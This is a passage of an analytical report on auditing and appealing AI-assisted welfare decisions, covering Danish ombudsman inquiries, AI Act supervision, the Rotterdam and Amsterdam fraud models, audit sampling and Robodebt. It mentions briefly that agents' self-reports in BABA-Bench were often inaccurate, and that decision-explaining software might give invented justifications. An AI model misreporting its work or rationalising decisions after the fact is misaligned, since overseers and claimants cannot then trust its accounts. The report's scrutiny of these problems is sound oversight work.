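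If a fifth of the cases were refusals, checking those fully and approving the rest quickly would take 840 of the 1,000 hours available each year. That would leave 160 hours for telephoning physiotherapists and inspecting bathtubs. The municipality could pay for more staff itself, but it would have to take the money from other services, such as schools or care homes.

The ministry has then affected how well caseworkers can check cases without giving any instruction about it. It can truthfully tell parliament that the law requires a person to decide every case. The municipality is legally responsible, and the caseworker signs the decision. The AI Act and the GDPR give the finance ministry no duty here, just as they don't cover a ministry that writes guidance.

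The US federal government puts similar pressure on the states over food benefits. States are increasingly using AI to help run their safety-net programmes and reduce caseloads, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). A health policy analyst told Axios that President Trump's 2025 budget act, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, had helped push states to do this. As passed, the act cuts the federal share of administrative costs for SNAP, the main food benefits programme, from half to a quarter from October 2026. It also makes states with high payment error rates pay part of the benefits from the 2028 budget year. The error rate counts wrong payments to households in the programme but not wrongful refusals, so states have a financial reason to check approvals more carefully than refusals.

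Savings targets also tend to assume that the time savings are real, but the Colorado officials saved only four seconds per questionnaire. According to the survey of public employees, rising expectations may absorb productivity gains. Measuring output alone would then overstate the benefits, and the survey's researchers advise employers to track workload and wellbeing too. If a ministry budgets for savings before anyone has measured them, the caseworker has to make up any shortfall, and checking is the easiest part of her job to shorten because nobody sees it.

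A ministry could reduce this risk by publishing how many minutes per case it assumed when setting its savings target, and for which kinds of case. Municipalities could then compare that figure with their measured checking times before the grant falls, and an ombudsman who found a pattern of hasty refusals could question both the ministry and the municipality about it. KL comments on draft rules on behalf of the Danish municipalities, so it would be well placed to demand the figure.

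## Records and audits

Suppose the resident in the shower case never appeals, and an auditor pulls her file two years later. It holds her application, the hospital's discharge letter and a signed refusal with neatly stated reasons. The auditor may notice that the application contradicts the letter. But the file doesn't show that another register held a physiotherapist's note, that an agent chose where to search, or how long the caseworker spent on the draft.

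### What an outsider needs to see

To reconstruct the agent's part in the refusal, somebody who was not there needs roughly the following.

| Record | What it would settle in the shower case |
|---|---|
| Model and version, with the date of each change | Whether the company had replaced the model shortly before the refusal |
| Instructions from the company and the municipality | Whether somebody had told the agent to search hospital records only |
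| Documents and register data, as they stood that day | What the agent knew when it weighed the evidence |
| Registers the agent could reach but did not query | That it skipped the physiotherapist's register |
| Actions, with times | That it never asked the resident for a recent medical statement |
| The agent's draft, before anyone edited it | Which sentences the software wrote |
| The caseworker's changes and the documents she opened | Whether she assessed the case herself |
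| The version of the law, guidance and local settings | How long an impairment had to last to count as "lasting" at the time |

Ordinary logs would omit the fourth row because they record only what a program did, and the mistake here was a search that never happened. The municipality therefore also has to store the list of registers the agent could reach that day, so that someone can compare it with the queries.

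An auditor can't make up for an incomplete record by running the case again. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the company may have withdrawn the model by then. Recording the model's name is not enough to identify the version used, since Simpson, Kozak and Doake saw results improve between March and April under the same name. The registers will also have changed.

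The software around the agent should log each query as it goes out. The agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for this log, since agents' reports in BABA-Bench were often wrong. The municipality should keep a copy of the log, because otherwise the vendor controls the evidence about its own product.

A log that copies everything the agent read creates a second archive of people's illnesses and debts, which could also leak. If a register agency can reproduce what its register contained on a given day, the municipality can store a reference instead of the data. The log also monitors the caseworker. If it shows that she opened no documents before signing, it should also show how many drafts her manager had assigned her that day, or it will only help others blame her.

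### What the duty to take notes already covers

The Danish Access to Public Administration Act already requires authorities to write down information that is important to a decision when they receive it by telephone or in another way that leaves no document. They must also note the essential steps in handling a case and file the documents they send and receive. A caseworker who calls a physiotherapist must therefore record what she learns if it is important to the decision. The duty should arguably be just as strong when an agent collects the information.

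Still, parliament wrote these rules for offices where people did the work. Authorities generally need to file an internal document only once it is final, so the agent's draft can disappear when the caseworker overwrites it. The rules also concern information the authority has received, so failing to look for the physiotherapist's note leaves nothing to file, though it may breach the separate duty to investigate the case properly.

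A real case in Glostrup, a municipality outside Copenhagen, raises the same problem. In July 2026 the broadcaster DR reported that one of the municipality's decisions contained an AI-generated passage. The municipality called this a clear mistake. Its guidelines let staff use AI, but not for handling cases or making decisions. In a letter to the municipality, *Glostrup Kommunes anvendelse af AI* (2026), Folketingets Ombudsmand asks what information the employee gave the tool, and how the municipality knows that it met its duties to take notes, investigate and give reasons. If nobody saved the prompt, the municipality has to rely on the employee's memory to answer the first question.

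Unofficial use of this kind is apparently growing. On 1 December 2026, after many reports of data breaches, the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, announced that it would focus more on personal data that ends up unintentionally in publicly available AI tools. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) covers companies as well as authorities. According to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026), public employees are sending the authority more and more reports of residents' data being shared with services such as ChatGPT. These reports include only cases that somebody noticed, and even a careful audit of the municipality's official agent will not detect this use.

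The agent's log should last as long as the rest of the case file. The AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but that minimum is far too short for faults like the one in the Danish benefits system KY. STAR found wrongful benefit reductions at the end of 2020, and municipalities were still counting them in 2022.

### Who may open what

Several bodies could ask for such a record, but their powers follow the boundaries between authorities, and a shared agent does not.

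| Body | What it can examine | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality's own auditors | Local files, spending and contracts | The company's model, unless the contract grants access, and models that national agencies run |
| National audit office | Ministries and national agencies | Ordinary municipal casework, in Denmark and the Netherlands |
| Data protection authority | Personal data at any authority or company | Whether the refusal was right under social law |
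| AI Act supervisor | The AI system itself, at the provider or the deployer | In Denmark, so far, everything except prohibited practices |
| Ankestyrelsen, in its supervisory role | Whether a municipality's general practice is lawful | Ministries and companies |
| Ombudsman | Municipalities and ministries | Private companies, and he recommends rather than orders |

In the British Housing Benefit scheme, neither the council's auditor nor the national one examines both the risk model and the claims it ranks. A council's auditor can check whether staff reviewed the claims that DWP had ranked as high risk, but cannot examine the model that ranked them. The National Audit Office can examine DWP, and in 2023 it reported that the department had only a limited ability to test its models for unfair effects on protected groups. However, it does not audit each council's claims, and those files contain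 the evidence about false alarms, such as a payment suspended while a pensioner was in hospital and a review that found nothing.

Ankestyrelsen, the Danish appeals board, also supervises municipalities and can examine a practice rather than a single decision. Its *Tilsynsudtalelse om ventelister på servicelovens område*, for example, addresses whether Odense's waiting lists for social services were lawful. A habit of signing refusals after three minutes might also qualify as a practice. A search setting that the company chose for 98 municipalities is harder to treat as a municipal practice, since no municipality chose it.

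Data protection authorities have the widest access to information, because the GDPR lets them demand it from ministries, municipalities and companies. Datatilsynet could ask the company why the agent reads hospital records but skips physiotherapy notes. It could find the processing unlawful, but it cannot decide whether the resident's impairment is lasting.

### What the Danish ombudsman asked

The ombudsman can question both levels of government, and in August 2026 he sent eight letters asking about municipalities' use of AI for case processing. Two went to Copenhagen and one each to Aarhus, Esbjerg, Glostrup, Hillerød, Odense and the digital ministry. He did not criticize the recipients in the letters and gave them eight weeks to reply. According to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities' use of AI for case processing* (2026), he will use the answers in his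 further work on AI, a focus area for the coming years.

The most important letter concerns a Copenhagen system that is the closest real Danish counterpart to the agent in the shower case. The system reads building applications and drafts either a decision or a letter about missing information, which a caseworker then revises. The city first tried it on allotment gardens, planned to move on to single-family houses in 2026 and expects to cover all building cases by early 2028. In Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Københavns Kommunes digitale byggesagsassistent 2.0 og andre AI-projekter* (2026), the ombudsman asks about

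- the legal basis, and whether the model can carry out a legal analysis at all
- the city's ability to explain a draft, including what the model based it on
- storage of the model's output and continuing checks of it
- the caseworker's responsibility, and training against automation bias
- statistics on how often caseworkers follow the drafts, and why
- tests before launch, and what the city does about errors that it or complainants discover

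Answering these questions well would require most rows of the record above. The rate at which caseworkers follow the drafts will be hard to interpret by itself, since 99% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that caseworkers aren't really checking them. It would become useful alongside the share of planted mistakes that caseworkers catch, which the ombudsman did not ask for.

The letter also discusses a warning from Copenhagen's citizens' adviser, an official who examines residents' complaints about the city. In March 2024 the adviser found that the city's guidelines on software robots concentrated on data protection and barely mentioned residents' other rights, such as the right to a properly investigated decision with reasons. A municipality could therefore pass every privacy check and still refuse the shower on incomplete evidence.

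Copenhagen's second letter is about software that orders job applicants' criminal records from the police, reads them and alerts a caseworker if a person needs to look. The software is used for staff recruitment rather than residents' cases, but it raises the familiar difficulty of checking cases that no person handles. In *Københavns Kommunes projekt om indhentelse af børne- og straffeattester* (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2026), the ombudsman asks how the city does this. He also quotes a KL article, according to which the project worked best when managers took responsibility, so that caseworkers did not feel to blame for the software's mistakes. This is considerate to caseworkers, but it means someone else must check the software's work.

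#### Two faults found from outside

The ombudsman learned of two faults without access to records. A journalist from ExtraFokus asked the chatbot Muni, which 43 municipalities now share, where to complain about a municipal decision. Muni replied that one could complain about a parliamentary election and referred the journalist to the election office. It gave the identical answer in two municipalities. When the journalist asked about a rejected application for home help, Muni explained the rules on loans for tenants' deposits. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Aarhus Kommunes chatbot og andre AI-projekter* (2026) asks Aarhus how the model interprets questions, whether the municipality stores the answers, and who is responsible for wrong guidance.

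A voicebot has answered Odense municipality's main phone number since June 2025. An employee of the Danish ombudsman who called while handling a complaint could not reach a person without entering a national identity number. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Odense Kommunes voicebot og andre AI-projekter* (2026) mentions this alongside questions about note-taking, stored output and other ways to reach the municipality.

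Anyone can test a chatbot this way, and an auditor with no technical powers could do it every month. But to test an agent that works inside the case system, the auditor would need the municipality's help to submit fictional applications and check the results.

#### Less detailed questions for the ministry

In *Hillerød Kommunes AI-projekter* (2026), Folketingets Ombudsmand made a general request for a list of the municipality's AI projects. If any of them selects residents for checks or profiles them, the ombudsman also asked whether the municipality can see the criteria and patterns behind the selection. Copenhagen, Aarhus and Odense got the same question. It is a good question because a municipality that answers no is admitting that it investigates people for reasons it does not know.

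The Ombudsman asked the digital ministry easier questions than it asked Copenhagen, and did not write to any company. The ministry is responsible, with KL and the regions, for three national projects: automated documentation, a digital assistant for residents and companies, and assistants and decision support for employees. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Storskalaprojekter mv* (2026) asks about their organisation, timetable, status and early lessons. It does not ask how a municipality will be able to explain the output of a tool supplied through a national project, or who is responsible for a fault in it. Copenhagen has to answer those questions about its own building system, and they are harder when 98 municipalities use the same tool.

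### Supervisors for one part of the AI Act

When B.T. reported in August that Denmark lacked a supervisor, this was true for most of the AI Act but not all of it. The Danish parliament (Folketinget) passed *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), which took effect in August 2025 and made the digitisation agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Datatilsynet and the courts' administration responsible for supervision. But their market surveillance covers only the practices that the AI Act prohibits. By September 2026 the digitisation agency had completed its first inspections of such practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)).

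The gap remained for other parts of the AI Act. Transparency rules, such as the duty to make clear to people that they are talking to a chatbot, took effect on 2 August 2026. B.T. quoted the ministry as saying it was still working on appointing authorities to supervise them. A bill from earlier in the year would have covered prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency, according to a committee paper from Folketinget, but it lapsed with the March election. The ministry planned to reintroduce it as early as possible in the parliamentary year that began in October, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. The draft act on public authorities' use of AI, which went out for consultation in September, is a separate bill.

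The delay has so far done little harm to residents in cases like the shower refusal, because the duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. But a new supervisor needs time to hire people who can examine in detail how an agent works, and municipalities are already signing contracts.

Under the existing act, supervisors can demand information, enter business premises without a court order, bring independent experts and carry out technical tests on site. The digitisation agency supervises the ban on social scoring, so it already seems to have the legal means to examine Udbetaling Danmark's fraud models, which Amnesty suspected of social scoring but could not fully inspect.

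#### One supervisor or several

KL wants the digitisation agency to supervise everything municipalities do under the AI Act. In its consultation reply on a bill that later lapsed, *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), KL objects that nobody had decided who would supervise high-risk systems, including those that affect access to public benefits. It expects that having several supervisors would lead to unclear rules and uneven practice. It also asks for practical guidance on using the technology lawfully and for money to cover the extra work.

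Municipalities have a good case for a single supervisor, since differing legal interpretations have already stopped projects in some places and not in others. But even with a single supervisor for the AI Act, Datatilsynet would still enforce the GDPR, which has caused most of their trouble, as the Copenhagen opinion showed.

The bigger objection concerns the agency's independence. The agency belongs to the ministry that is rolling out the three national projects with KL, and it ran the consultation on the act that would permit more AI in casework. If one of those projects harmed residents, the agency would have to investigate its own ministry and KL, which had asked for the agency to be the supervisor. Having the agency provide guidance and another body carry out inspections would be somewhat less convenient for municipalities but would avoid this conflict.

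### Rotterdam: an audit with the model in hand

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. It ranked them by a risk score between 0 and 1, and on average the city investigated the top 1,000 a year. Some had to send bank statements, and others received home visits in which inspectors reportedly counted toothbrushes.

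The Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's audit office, examined the algorithm first. It named fluency in Dutch as an example of a variable that could lead to unwanted discrimination. An auditor can tell from a list of variables that language plays some role, but not how large that role is, because that depends on how the model combines 315 inputs.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's model on real cases only because the city released data by mistake. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of authorities to hand over its trained model, and it did so after nearly two years of requests and sometimes contentious negotiation. Citing privacy, the city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of each variable in a web file whose source code contained the data. The data did not include names, and the journalists kept it under strict access rules.

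The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree gives a person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, and each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. The combined values become the score. The inputs included caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance. No auditor could tell from reading 500 trees whether the model treats women worse than men, so the journalists ran experiments.

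In one test they compared how often men and women in the data ended up in the highest-scoring tenth. The drawback is that women in the data may also be younger, or poorer, and the model may be reacting to that. In the other test they copied the whole dataset twice, made everyone in the first copy a man and everyone in the second a woman, and scored both. Now each person differed from their double only in gender, so any difference in the score came from the gender variable. The test for equal treatment is

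P(high risk | woman, other facts c) = P(high risk | man, other facts c)

for every combination of other facts *c*. They repeated this for each of the 315 variables. Parents, young people, women, people who shared a home, people short of money and people with addictions scored higher, and so did people with poor Dutch.

The city could have found much of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether people were overrepresented among the high scores because of their gender, age, district or relationship status. The internal handbook did not mention the script, and Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. But the city said it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove.

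Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection. If random checks of 100 households found ten violations, checks of 100 households chosen by the model would find 15, and the other 85 households would go through an investigation that found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom the journalists consulted, called the result "essentially random guessing". That is harsh, because the improvement was real, though small, but she seems right that the city should not have used the model.

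The journalists could not establish whether the higher scores were wrong, because the city did not release figures on how often investigators found violations in each group. The training data was also unrepresentative of all recipients. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence that some groups were treated with more suspicion, but weaker evidence that the scores were wrong more often for those groups. An official auditor with a right to the investigation results could have quickly checked the error rates.

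### Amsterdam: a fairer model that failed its trial

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications needed closer examination, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review and its partners. The city left out gender, nationality and age, used only 15 factors, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also hired outside reviewers and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

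Tests on past cases showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other facts correlated with it. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, where it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often and did not outperform the caseworkers. The city dropped the project that November.

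The trial succeeded as an audit because Amsterdam decided in advance what to measure, ran the model on live applications before relying on it, and stopped when the results were bad. The trial also suggests that developers cannot rely on correcting bias once in the training data. The correction did not carry over to the 2023 applicants, who were different people from those in the old files.

After testing its Smart Check algorithm, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to examine. The caseworkers may well have biases of their own, and nobody has tested them as rigorously as the city tested Smart Check. Municipalities seldom compare an algorithm with the people it would replace, but Amsterdam could reach its verdict on Smart Check only because it made that comparison.

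### What national audit offices have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the central government, surveyed 70 public bodies about their AI in 2024. They reported 433 systems. For more than half, they had not assessed the risks, and for about a third of those in use, they did not know whether the systems performed as expected. The auditors had to rely on the bodies' own answers, but an organisation has little reason to claim it knows less than it does.

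In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements on governance, data, privacy, security and ethics. Six failed. The police, for example, had not checked a system that forecast where crimes would occur for bias. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office studied automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and driving licences. It found that automation had made decisions faster and more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to check whether the decisions were correct.

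The Dutch requirements are public, so a municipal audit office can apply them to its own city's software, but it could not examine a model from which the city only receives scores. Joint audits would help, with the national office examining the shared model while local auditors trace its output through the case files. Audit offices could agree to this without waiting for a new supervisor, as long as the law lets them share their findings.

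### What registers leave out

Some governments publish registers of their algorithms so that outsiders know what exists, but these registers can omit whole systems. The Dutch audit of 2024 found that only 5% of the reported AI systems were in the national algorithm register. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 15 of 20 federal agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Like KL's map in Denmark, the registers depend on what each organisation chooses or remembers to enter.

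An entry can also omit the most important fact. On KL's map, the entry for Copenhagen's building project lists better input data, software robots, a chatbot that answers questions about building rules, and a partnership to develop "case-supporting tools". It omits that the software drafts decisions, a fact the ombudsman quoted from a press release and a newsletter.

Registers usually give a system's purpose and owner. They rarely give the error rate, the number of cases, the share of drafts that caseworkers change, or the date of the last model update, although these would tell residents and auditors more. National models also tend to be missing from local registers, because the municipality only uses the score. No register would have listed the tool behind the paragraph in Glostrup, since the municipality's own rules forbade using AI that way.

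A register helps auditors find out whom to ask, but an auditor who treats it as a complete list of systems to examine will miss the ones their owners know least about.

### How many files to check

Even with a good record, auditors cannot read everything. If 4% of an agent's decisions are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over all cases, the chance that *n* random files are all correct is 0.96ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 74. An auditor who reads 74 random files therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At half an hour per file, reading them takes about 37 hours.

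However, agents' mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes mistakes only in cases where the person's newest medical document comes from a hospital. If those are 5% of all cases and the agent gets 4% of them wrong, one file in 500 contains a mistake. A random sample of 74 files then has about a 14% chance of including one, and the auditor needs about 1,500 files for a 95% chance. If the auditor samples only the hospital cases, 74 files are enough for the same 95% chance.

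| Where the mistakes are | Where the auditor draws files | Files for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of all cases | All cases | 74 |
| 4% of a group that makes up 5% of cases | All cases | About 1,500 |
| 4% of the same group | The group only | 74 |
| The same, if the auditor recognises 60% of mistakes | The group only | 124 |

The auditor has to guess in advance which group to test. Good candidates are unusual cases, such as those in which the agent queried fewer registers than normal, relied on an old document or found conflicting accounts. Only a detailed log can identify these cases. Testing ten such groups would take 740 files, half as many as the random sample, but any group nobody thought of would remain untested.

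The last row of the table assumes that the auditor sometimes misses a mistake, but an auditor who reads only the file will always miss the one in the shower refusal, because the physiotherapist's note is not there. Reading more files would not help. To find the note, she has to search the registers again herself or ask the resident.

A single municipality also has too few cases for this kind of sampling. With 500 home adaptations a year, it would have about 25 cases in the risky group, one of them wrongly decided. It would have to read 475 of the 500 files at random to be 95% sure of finding that one. If it knows the group, it can read all 25, but one mistake won't reveal a shared fault. Across the 98 municipalities in the invented example, the group contains 2,450 cases, 98 of them wrong. A national sample of 74 would require, on average, less than one file from each municipality. In Denmark,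 Ankestyrelsen or the ombudsman could ask for those files, and KL could organise the sample voluntarily, but no Danish body has a standing duty to draw it.

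## Appeals, and why they did not stop Robodebt

Auditors have to look for wrong decisions, while an appeal starts with the person the decision harmed. Appeals also have more force than most audits because an appeal body can overturn the decision. But Australia's Robodebt scheme is a warning against relying on them. Tribunal members rejected the scheme's method in more than 400 cases, and the government kept using it until two recipients sued.

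### From the letter to the court

The resident in the shower case learns of the refusal from a letter, and her chances on appeal depend on how much the municipality tells her in it. If the municipality writes only that the medical evidence doesn't show a lasting impairment, she will probably assume that somebody read all the evidence. If it names the hospital's discharge letter as the only medical document, she can see at once that nothing from her physiotherapist was included.

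In Denmark her complaint would first go back to the municipality, which has to reconsider the decision before the national appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, receives the case. Many other countries have a similar internal review. A second caseworker might call the physiotherapist, but if she reopens the file in the same system, the agent will probably run the same search and find the same letter.

Ankestyrelsen can confirm the refusal, change it or annul it. Social- og Boligministeriet's *Læsevejledning til Danmarkskort*, a ministry guide to the appeal statistics, explains that the board sends a case back for a new decision if essential information is missing and the board can't obtain it. After that the resident can sue, but few people have the money and patience to do so over a shower. A court can settle what "lasting" means for everyone the statute covers.

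| Stage | What it can change in the shower case | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with reasons | Nothing directly, but it shows the resident what to dispute | The refusal |
| Internal review | This decision, and local practice if managers notice a pattern | The company's search and the ministry's guidance |
| Appeal board | This decision, and other municipalities' practice if they follow its rulings | The search, until somebody orders a change |
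| Court | This decision, the reading of the statute, and guidance that conflicts with it | The statute itself in most cases, and the software until somebody rewrites it |

A national rule or model can go unreviewed at all four stages, because appeal bodies review decisions, and neither a search setting nor a risk score is normally a decision. Australia's High Court held in 1990 that the term generally covers only the final outcome of a process, according to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Terry Carney, a legal scholar and former tribunal member who heard benefit appeals, would keep scores that select people for investigation out of individual appeals. He reasons that such a score does no more harm than a human investigator who chooses which file to open first, and that regulators should deal with any bias in it. His reasoning is convincing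 for a score that only orders a queue, but less so for the Dutch childcare model, because officials stopped a parent's payments based on the score.

Local reviewers also lack information. An English council officer who reconsiders a suspended Housing Benefit claim cannot find out why DWP's model ranked it so high. The Dutch judges who ruled on SyRI never saw its risk model. A reviewer who does trace a mistake to shared software can correct only the case under appeal, because neither the company nor the ministry is a party to it.

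### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

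This right concerns decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so after SCHUFA it applies to a refusal signed by a caseworker only if the software played a decisive part in it. Article 86 of the AI Act is wider. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. Article 86 will probably matter little before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

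The municipality in the shower case could satisfy Article 86 by writing that software collected the documents and drafted the letter, and that the hospital's forecast decided the case. That would be true, but the resident still wouldn't learn about the register the agent skipped. The kind of explanation the court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* would be more useful to her. If she read that a recent medical statement could have changed the outcome, she could ask her physiotherapist for one that week.

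An explanation can also be false. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an American paper on AI in public administration, recommends safeguards to ensure that software explaining decisions to claimants gives the actual reasons and not a justification invented afterwards to discourage appeals. The paper concedes that letters by human officials have the same weakness, because outsiders can't see how an official reasoned. An agent could do better, since a municipality that logs the agent's queries can check the explanation against the log.

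### Sixty out of a thousand

Suppose municipalities wrongly refuse 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 60% of those win, appeals correct 60 refusals. The other 40 lose despite having a good case, and 900 never appeal. The appeal board sees only the people who appeal, so its success rate is no evidence about the other 900. A board that never made a mistake would still help only 100 people, while doubling the share who appeal would help 120 even if the board were no more accurate.

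The Danish ministry responsible for social affairs gives a similar warning about its own statistics. In an example from its guide (Social- og Boligministeriet, 2025), people appeal against 12 of a municipality's 516 decisions, or about 2%, and the board overturns seven of the 12, or 58%. The ministry points out that the 58% describes the quality of those 12 decisions and not of the 504 that nobody appealed.

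The national figures have the same limitation. In 2024 Ankestyrelsen decided nearly 20,000 municipal cases about social and employment matters. It ruled on the substance of just over 17,000 and overturned 31% of those (more than 5,000 decisions). The 31% isn't comparable with the 60% in the invented example, because many people appeal against refusals that were correct. It also doesn't show that municipalities get 31% of all their decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have reason to.

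Most of the overturned cases had gaps and were sent back to the municipality. In Aarhus the board overturned 39% of the social cases it reviewed, changing 6% and sending back 33%. In Aalborg it changed 9% and sent back 32%, according to Københavns Kommune's *Faktaark til Ankestyrelsens Danmarkskort over omgørelsesprocenter for 2024 på socialområdet*. Across the country, the board changed or annulled 7.1% of social cases, the ministry told a committee of Folketinget. A case sent back counts as overturned even if the municipality then reaches the same result.

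An agent that skips a register produces this kind of gap. If the board noticed the gap in the shower case, it would probably send the case back to the municipality, which might give it to the same agent again. The board's order therefore has to name the missing evidence, because an instruction to investigate further would leave the agent to work out what was missing.

Ankestyrelsen can also supervise a municipality's general practice, which could reach people who never appeal. But the Danish parliamentary state auditors, in criticism published by the national audit office (Rigsrevisionen, 2025), found that this supervision had long processing times and poor documentation and follow-up. They warned that municipalities and regions might have continued unlawful practices as a result. Ankestyrelsen had issued only advisory statements and had never used sanctions such as fines. The auditors attributed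 this mainly to the law, which makes sanctions difficult when breaches come from poor casework rather than a deliberate council decision. Software faults would nearly always count as poor casework.

### Robodebt

Robodebt shows how an authority can lose appeal after appeal without changing anything. It was a national scheme with no municipal involvement, so it cannot show how local caseworkers would have behaved. Two federal departments shared responsibility for it. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits under the name Centrelink and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was in charge of policy and legislation. After a change of government, the scheme was investigated by a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Most of the following account comes from the overview in the commission's final report, which Tasmanian Times'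 *Report* (2023) reprints.

#### How averaging created debts

Australian law based these benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it, whatever they earned later in the year. For years DHS had compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff treated a difference only as grounds for an inquiry. Each year they investigated the 20,000 or so most suspicious files by asking the person about the discrepancy and, if that didn't settle it, asking the employer for exact pay details.

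Under Robodebt, DHS treated the employer's total as sufficient proof. If a person didn't respond or couldn't disprove the figure, software divided the total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole financial year.

A student might receive a benefit from July to December and work from January to June, which together make up one Australian tax year. She earns nothing in the first 13 fortnights and $1,000 in each of the next 13, for a total of $13,000. The software spreads that total over all 26 fortnights, or $500 each. Under benefit rates invented for this example, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150.

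| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | None, because she didn't claim |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | $425 | Not relevant |
| Apparent overpayment | $175 | None |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $2,275, and a 10% penalty raises it to about $2,500, although she was never overpaid. The method gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight of the period. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that this was unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and particularly for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

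By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version of the scheme.

#### The burden of proof

DHS had the legal power to ask employers for pay records, but it left that work to the recipients. They had to account for income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

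Many people never saw the first letter, because DHS sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. DHS also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters, so that recipients would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could foresee that averaging would apply to most cases.

Answering could be just as costly. If the student in the example confirmed online that she had earned $13,000 that year, she would be telling the truth, but nobody warned her that the software would then average the sum over the whole year. DHS had once examined about 20,000 files a year, but by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notifications a week.

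#### Legal advice that nobody acted on

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at DSS warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, DHS told the ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the legal changes it needed.

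By 3 March the draft for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, and its drafters falsely wrote that the method of assessing income would stay the same and that no legislation was necessary. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The expected savings had barely changed, so the commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. An honest proposal would have required parliament to cut people's past entitlements years later.

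The division between the departments made this easier. DSS knew the law but depended on DHS to describe what the software would do. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the cabinet submission.

In early 2017, after weeks of news reports about false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. DSS gave him a new legal opinion that accepted averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and incorrectly said that DHS had since adjusted the process. The anti-corruption commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, who included Morrison. It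 referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report listed many technical problems but concluded that the system's rules accurately captured the law. From then on, ministers and officials cited it as independent proof that Robodebt was legal, which left recipients worse off than if the Ombudsman had never investigated.

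#### Winning in private

A person who wanted to dispute a debt first had to work out how DHS had calculated it, which the debt notices did not explain. The case then went through two internal reviews, the first by the original decision-maker, which DHS required although no statute did, and the second by a specialist review officer. DHS also often avoided issuing the formal decision that a person needed to appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Carney calculates that only one wrong debt in 2,000 reached external review.

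The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, while its second tier held public hearings. In March 2017 Carney, then a first-tier member, ruled that the averaging system was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. Other members agreed. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal refused to accept a debt because it was based on averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful. Carney puts the number of adverse rulings at around 210, probably because he counts only those that rejected the method itself.

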